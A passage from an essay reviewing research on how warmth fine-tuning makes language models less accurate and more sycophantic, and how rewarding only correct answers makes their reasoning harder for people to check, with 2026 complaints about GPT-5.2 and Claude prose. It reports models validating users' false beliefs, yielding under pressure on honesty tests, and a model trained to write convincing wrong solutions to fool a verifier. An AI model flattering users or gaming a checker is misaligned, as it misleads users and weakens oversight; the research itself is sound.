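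The comparison is imperfect because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. Cold replies were also more concise and direct, which could improve accuracy and so hide some damage from the training. The researchers also had to train the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate because its training was unstable.

Finally, they instructed the same three models to be warm without fine-tuning them. Accuracy again fell in many cases, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 points for Llama-70b, when the user stated a false belief. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the only way warmth becomes linked to errors.

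### A reply: the conversations may be to blame

None of these checks included a model trained on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at a larger scale, using 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

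| Model | TruthfulQA, original replies | TruthfulQA, warm | TriviaQA, original replies | TriviaQA, warm | MedQA, original replies | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

Averaged over the nine comparisons, training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from the mismatch between old, meandering ChatGPT conversations and single factual questions, much as Gudibande and colleagues suspected in 2023.

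That explanation is convincing for these three models but less so for the earlier result, because the effects differ. Training on the original replies also lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 14 points and DeepSeek's by 27, which looks like general damage. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their mathematics scores, and their cold models, trained on the same conversations, were almost unharmed. Their dataset was about a tenth of the size and most of their models were much larger, so they may have avoided the damage that Shi and colleagues observed. Nobody has yet trained the same model on original, warm and cold replies to the same conversations.

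The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, in which a model can't soften its answer. On their sycophancy test, the original Llama resisted the user's opinion only 3.7% of the time, so its score could hardly fall.

Some of their own results also suggest that warmth itself may lower accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the warmth instructions from the earlier study, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. This involved no further training, so a mismatch in training data cannot explain the drop. The effect varied greatly by model and task. The same instructions halved Llama's medical reasoning score but raised its GSM8K score from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because such a detailed prompt also encouraged it to reason.

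### Why warmth may differ from layout

In their imitation experiments, Gudibande and colleagues showed that a model doesn't gain knowledge by learning a style. Ibrahim and colleagues found in their warmth experiments that a new style can interfere with a model's use of knowledge it already has. A model trained to use ChatGPT's bullet points and one trained to sound like a friend may therefore be unreliable for different reasons.

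Changing a model's tone may be riskier than changing the layout of its answers. People who want to preserve a friendship often soften hard truths, tell white lies or avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns to write more warmly may also do more of these things, because they occur alongside warm language in the text it originally learned from. Numbered lists and short sentences have no obvious connection with agreeing. Ratings can strengthen the link between warmth and agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on models' habits of speech, notes that answers matching a user's stated view often earn higher preference ratings.

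In this experiment, the link between style and reliability came partly from the training data. The rewriting instructions asked for validation and reassurance, and a model could easily go from validating a user's feelings to validating their factual claims. A style that was merely informal and friendly might have reduced reliability less.

The larger gap when users stated false beliefs supports this account, but agreement with users can't explain the whole gap, because more than half of it remained when users expressed no belief. Questions about common misconceptions or conspiracy theories may still suggest a false belief for a model to agree with, but the warm models also made more mistakes on ordinary trivia questions, which don't.

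A direct test would train copies of one model on the same conversations, changing only layout for one copy, only sentence length for another and only warmth for a third. None of these studies did so. The closest evidence comes from the cold training, which substantially changed the models' style and left their accuracy roughly the same or better.

### Keeping the tone without the errors

One approach is to teach a model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be warm with emotional content and direct with factual content. Its GSM8K score stayed within 1.1 points of its score with a neutral prompt, and the instruction gave the best TriviaQA result of the eight prompts they tried.

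They also built a training set of 4,803 examples from the training portions of datasets similar to their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, called adaptive, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Even with uniformly warm training, no model lost more than 3 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. But the training resembled the tests, a similarity that had also helped LLaMA on Natural Questions in 2023, and this time Shi and colleagues had no neutral-toned version for comparison. The models may also have kept their accuracy because they had hardly become warmer. An automated judge's empathy rating of their replies to mental-health questions rose by 0.14 points for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek and fell by 0.39 for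 Qwen. Warm training on the ShareGPT conversations had raised it by 0.81, 0.94 and 0.05 respectively. But other measures of empathy favored the warm models in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often by very little.

Uniform warmth was more clearly harmful on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states when asked neutrally. Honesty scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. With adaptive tone, they fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and rose by 20 for Qwen. These scores are erratic, since Qwen's had risen by more than 30 points after training on the ShareGPT conversations in any tone. Still, the pattern fits the idea that constant warmth makes a model more likely to yield to pressure. Adaptive tone also had drawbacks, including an 11-point drop in Llama's HumanEval score.

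Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding a model for both warmth and accuracy, or training it on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Accuracy would have to be part of the reward because training mainly for empathy can reduce it. In a small trial, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B mainly to earn high empathy scores. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined.

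Cheung and Yang (2026) tried something close to the second proposal in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They rewrote training conversations to make the users blunt and skeptical and the model's replies warm and calming, so that the examples paired a kind tone with holding firm. All four models they trained became warmer and complied with harmful requests less often than before. Cheung and Yang tested safety rather than factual accuracy, and the models' MMLU scores fell modestly, so it isn't clear whether the method would stop a warm model from agreeing that the Earth is flat.

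## Training for correct answers and what it does to prose

Training a model to sound warmer may make it less accurate, and rewarding it for correct answers can change its prose as a side effect. Developers use such rewards in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Researchers at OpenAI measured the effect on prose in a controlled experiment in 2024. In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that some of their newer models wrote worse than older ones, despite being better at technical work.

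### Rewarding only the final answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on school-level mathematics problems. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, and the model has to work out how many are left. A program checks only the model's final answer against the known one, 48.

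A solution is legible if a reader can easily check it, as when the model writes that Alex sold 72 glasses and then subtracts 72 from 120. If the model instead tries three methods, loses track of the units and still ends with 48, the solution is much harder to check but earns the same reward. A legible solution doesn't have to describe how the model actually found the answer, as long as a reader can tell whether the argument holds.

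The experiment started with a model lightly trained on mathematics, including proofs and derivations written by people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct final answers, with only a small penalty for departing from its original writing style. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Eventually the solutions reached the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

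To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than that, along with problems for which the models had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions.

The checkers could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model had written them. They made noticeably more mistakes and took longer with solutions from the model trained only for correctness. The decline was largest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to check.

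### Rewarding solutions that a smaller model can check

The remedy was to reward solutions that were both correct and convincing to a verifier, a much smaller model that scores each solution. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the larger model.

The researchers trained the verifier like a reward model, except that they used the known answer to each problem, rather than a human vote, to decide which of two solutions was better. They also trained the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions so that the verifier could learn from them to catch subtle mistakes.

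The larger model writes several solutions to a problem. The program subtracts their average verifier score from each solution's own score. Calling the result V, the reward is

- V, if V is above zero and the answer is correct
- −V, if V is above zero and the answer is incorrect
- −1, if V is zero or below, whether or not the answer is correct

Here is an invented example with four solutions, whose average score is 1.5.

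| Final answer | Verifier's score | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |

The correct but unconvincing solution in the third row gets a lower reward than the wrong one above it. This prevents the model from earning a reward for a correct answer that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving every correct solution the verifier's score and every incorrect one a fixed penalty, which puts correctness first. Training went less well, although they may not have found the best settings.

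They repeated the process in rounds, each time returning both models to their starting state and training the verifier on a wider mixture of solutions from earlier rounds. The larger model's solutions became more accurate from round to round, and people became better and faster at checking them.

| Training of the larger model | Accuracy on the problems | How well people could check its solutions |
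|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest | Well |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | Highest | Noticeably worse, and more slowly |
| Rewarded for correct answers that convince the verifier | In between | About as well as the starting model's |

Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the last two rows a legibility tax. The model trained for legibility solved substantially more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

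The researchers were surprised that writing for a small model made solutions easier for people to check, because no person had judged any solutions during training. The verifier's size seems to matter, since a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the larger model's computing power made training unstable. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. When asked for the father's age, which is 45, the model wrote sentence after sentence about introducing useful notation and answered 385 dollars.

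When the verifier was as large as the model it was checking, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The evidence is weaker here because the human judgments came from a pilot study of ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. In the same pilot, rewarding a model only for convincing the verifier, as RLHF does with a reward model, did not clearly help people check its solutions.

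The experiment shows that training for correct answers can make a model's writing harder to check. It is weaker evidence of how large this effect is in general, because it used one set of fairly easy problems and gave readers only 45 seconds. Readers with more time might have coped better with the long solutions.

Requiring clear writing may also have reduced accuracy more than necessary. In this experiment, a single text served as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader, so any rule about clear writing also limited how the model could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable argument. The second model could then write clearly with little or no loss of accuracy.

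### GPT-5.2

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it promoted the model as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. The GPT-5.2 announcement gave more space to spreadsheets, presentations, coding and tool use, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. It also mentioned better technical writing in one version of the model.

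At a meeting with developers in January 2026, a questioner told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, and said even models built for coding should write well.

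This is a clear admission that the writing had got worse. It doesn't show that better reasoning caused the decline, because the two models differed in many ways and OpenAI did not release a version of GPT-5.2 trained with more attention to prose.

Some of the complaints about GPT-5.2 were about its reliability rather than its style. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a review by the blogger Mehul Gupta, who disliked the model's "flatter tone". Gupta also reported that when GPT-5.2 worked on contracts and other real documents, it forgot earlier details, contradicted itself and misread cross-references. One review can't establish how common these failures were, but users who say a model has got worse may be reacting to its mistakes as well as its prose.

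### Claude after Opus 4.6

Claude's writing also drew complaints in 2026. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) objected to its "short punchy sentences" and said that Anthropic's own essays and research summaries sound nothing like it. cmart thought GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 write more normally, and concluded that Anthropic must have chosen Claude's voice at least half deliberately.

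cmart considered whether the style had come from RLHF, with voters repeatedly choosing the catchier of two sentences, but doubted it. Authors have always had reasons to write in whatever style readers like, and centuries of this did not make books sound like Claude. This argument is weaker than it looks. Someone comparing two chatbot answers reads differently from someone choosing a book, and training can exaggerate a mild preference.

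On September 23, 2026, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, gave another explanation when addressing why Opus 4.6 had been the last Anthropic model to write well. IT之家 reported the remarks in the Chinese news article *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026).

According to Kernion, Anthropic focused more on mathematics and code in the models after Opus 4.6. These models also had a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other AI models, which Kernion considers the main cause of their peculiar style, nicknamed "Claudeish". A language model can process far more details at once than a person can, and it picks up on subtler hints, so explanations that suit it are too dense for people. Kernion compared this to how people who talk only among themselves can develop speech habits that outsiders struggle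 to follow.

Kernion traced the problem to reinforcement learning, where some rewards favor text that models understand well and others favor text that people understand well. The more a developer trains a model on mathematics and code, the more the developer has to reward concise, readable explanations to compensate.

Kernion presumably knows far more about Claude's training than outside critics do, but this is an engineer's interpretation, not an experimental result, and it combines several changes that happened together. It also describes a different fault from the one that bothered cmart. A text can be too dense without being punchy, although a model that has learned to leave out connecting words might well write prose that is both.

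### Clearer writing in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the day before Kernion's explanation appeared. The company said that communication had been a concern for Opus 5 users and that the new model communicated better (Oberoi, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*). Early testers found its writing clearer and its messages easier to scan during long working sessions. A software engineer at Ramp wrote that "verbose, hard-to-follow output" had been their biggest frustration with leading models and that Opus 5.5 fixed it. Anthropic chose which testers to quote, so their comments show only what some users liked.

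Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* describes the model's reports on its work as plain about what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user. The guide also describes the model as much less likely than Opus 5 to give a wrong figure or cite the wrong source.

The clearer prose came with large gains in ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 lists improvements over Opus 5 in coding, mathematical and scientific reasoning, and long professional tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to make every page of a web app load faster. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved.

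Six days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) made similar claims for a cheaper model. The company says that Sonnet 5.5, like Opus 5.5, writes more clearly than the previous generation. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5.

Kernion liked Opus 5.5's writing more than that of any model since Opus 4.6, but would not say it was better than Opus 4.6's. Some users soon found new faults. In November, a complaint on Hacker News that Opus 5.5 was condescending led micjm (2026) to test the claim in *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*. micjm took the final messages from about 3,000 contests between AI agents, removed the agents' identities, and asked an automated judge which message in each pair was more condescending. Of the 12 models, Opus 5.5 ranked as the most condescending and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol as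 the least.

The more condescending models also tended to rank higher with voters on AgentDuel, the leaderboard that the contests came from. micjm thought the correlation of 0.57 looked real, but with only 12 models, the plausible range runs from about zero to 0.86. When micjm had the same judge rate confidence, those ratings did not rise with leaderboard scores, which is evidence against the explanation that voters like confident answers and the judge mistakes confidence for condescension. The remaining possibilities are that voters like being talked down to or that more capable models are more condescending.

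The ranking is relative, so even the top-ranked model may not be very condescending. A clear message can still annoy its reader. If micjm's judge is accurate, Anthropic may have fixed one fault in Claude's prose and left or introduced another.

Particular phrases come and go in the same way. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes what happens to a verbal tic in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users notice it, report it as a bug, track it on a website and print it on a mug, and then it disappears in the next model. In the best-known example, from July 2025, Claude Code asked a user whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied, "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav points out that such phrases come from training, not from a setting, so only a new model can change them.

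### Graphite's comparison of word use

Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) measured some of these changes. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, had ten models write articles on 9,974 topics for which it also had human-written web articles from before ChatGPT. It gave all the models the same prompt, without asking them to imitate a person or avoid typical AI phrases.

The main measure, divergence, compares how often each word appears in a model's articles and in the human ones. A score of zero would mean every word was equally common in both. Graphite also had Claude Opus 5 rate articles on 1,000 of the topics for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for using metaphor and flourish instead of saying things directly. The table combines these ratings with the divergence scores from Franzen (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*.

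| Articles by | Divergence from human word use | Mannered prose, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0 by definition | 6.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 |

Opus 5.5's word use was 19% closer to the human articles than Opus 5's, and its prose was much less mannered. GPT-6 Astra's word use was about twice as far from the human articles as Opus 5.5's, and slightly further than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.101. But Astra's prose was less mannered than either Claude model's. The mannered-prose scores depend on one model's judgment, though that model did not favor its own articles, which received the worst score in the table.

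A model can use words much as humans do and still write unclearly. Divergence ignores word order, so scrambling a clear article into nonsense would not change its score. The human articles aren't necessarily well written, and a model could move closer to them by copying their clichés. Graphite's chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, told Franzen that the study was not a judgment of quality.

Graphite also counted "tells", words and phrases that a model uses at least twice as often as human writers do. It found 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Kernion treats Opus 4.6 as a better writer than Opus 5 even though Opus 4.6 has more tells, which suggests that fewer tells do not necessarily mean better prose.

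Some well-known tells almost disappeared. Opus 5.5 used 99% fewer em dashes than Opus 5, and far fewer than the human writers. It also used "is genuinely" much less often. But it used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "this matters" 116 times as often as people. Druck guesses that developers test for the most notorious habits and try to remove them. This would make a model harder to recognize, but not necessarily make its explanations easier to follow.

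Graphite's web articles are also a poor test of Kernion's account, which concerns dense technical explanations. A model might write a pleasant article about gardening and still produce an unreadable summary of a code change.

### Neglect

Altman said GPT-5.2's prose got worse because OpenAI neglected it while working on other things. Further training changes a model's writing even when nobody intends it to. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model rewarded only for correct answers started out writing legibly and ended up almost unintelligible. A developer therefore has to work to keep a model's prose as good as it was.

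If neglect is the whole explanation, enough attention to writing should restore the prose without making the model less capable. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fit this prediction, since both reportedly write more clearly than their predecessors and do better on technical work. Neglect would be a convenient explanation for a developer because it implies that the problem is easy to fix, whereas Kernion called the problem hard.

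### A real trade-off

Accuracy and clear writing trade off if a model can't reach its highest accuracy while writing clearly, however much its developer works on its prose. The legibility tax is the most direct evidence of such a trade-off. Some of Pan and colleagues' results on code comments also suggest one, since four models lost accuracy when told to leave out comments and other explanatory text.

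The Claude 5.5 models are consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and readable prose. Suppose an older model could solve 70 of 100 problems with unreadable solutions or 67 with readable ones, and its developer released the unreadable version. A newer model can solve 85 or 82, and the developer releases the readable version. Users see both accuracy and prose improve, even though the newer model solves three fewer problems than it would with unreadable solutions. Sonnet 5.5's Terminal-Bench score rose by 60 percentage points, which would hide a loss of that size.

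But the trade-off is probably smaller for current models than for those in the 2024 experiment. Opus 5.5 always thinks before it replies, and users may not see that thinking. This resembles the separation that Kirchner and colleagues recommended. The model can reason in whatever form works best and then write its reply for a reader, so a demand for clear replies need not interfere much with its reasoning. Training for clear prose could still take developers' limited time and computing power away from training for mathematics.

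### The wrong reader

Unlike neglect, Kernion's account implies that training did improve Claude's explanations, but for other models to read. A dense summary would then count as a success under the rewards used in training. Putting more effort into explanations would not help if models continued to judge them.

Several earlier results make this plausible. Shortening comments did not clearly harm the small models in Pan and colleagues' tests, and Lukassen and colleagues' newer judges marked down padding even in the better answer. A model trained to satisfy readers like these might learn to drop repetition and reminders that a person needs. But nobody has shown that this happened to Claude.

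Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that the verifier's size matters. Writing for a much smaller verifier made solutions easier for people to check, while writing for an equally large one apparently did not. If Claude learned to explain things to models as capable as itself, it would have been in the second situation. A developer might therefore be able to keep using automated readers if they are weak enough to fail to follow the text where a person would. But the results come from school mathematics, which is very different from a summary of a large software project, and a small model may have trouble in different places than a person.

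Neglect is the best supported explanation for GPT-5.2, though the evidence is mostly Altman's word. Kernion's explanation fits Claude better, because it accounts for prose that is dense rather than careless. The two can occur together. A developer that rewards explanations other models understand, without checking whether people understand them too, is neglecting its human readers.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

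A developer could distinguish neglect from a trade-off by giving several copies of one partly trained model the same training in mathematics and code, varying only the strength of the reward for replies that people could check. If the copy with the most readable replies solved as many problems as the copy rewarded only for correctness, neglect would be the better explanation. If accuracy fell steadily as readability rose, the trade-off would be real, and the developer could measure its size. The developer should run the test both with and without private reasoning before the reply, since the trade-off might exist only when the model has to reason in front of the reader.

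Testing Kernion's explanation requires a different comparison. Researchers would reward one copy of a model when another model could answer questions about its explanations, and a second copy when people could. Models and people would then answer questions about both sets of explanations. If Kernion is right, each group should do best with the explanations written for it. If both groups struggled with the same explanations, the problem would be bad writing.

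A cheaper study could use models that already exist. Researchers could take one correct program, have Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each explain it, and remove any explanation with a mistake. Programmers would then use only the explanation to predict what the program does with new inputs. Their accuracy and speed would measure clarity without relying on readers' tastes in prose, which often differ. The study would also show how much Claude's technical writing declined after Opus 4.6. So far, the evidence for this is mostly complaints and the opinion of an engineer who worked on Claude's writing.

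Anthropic may already have part of the answer. If it made Opus 5.5 more readable by changing the balance of rewards, as Kernion's account suggests, its training records should show whether math and coding scores fell after the change.
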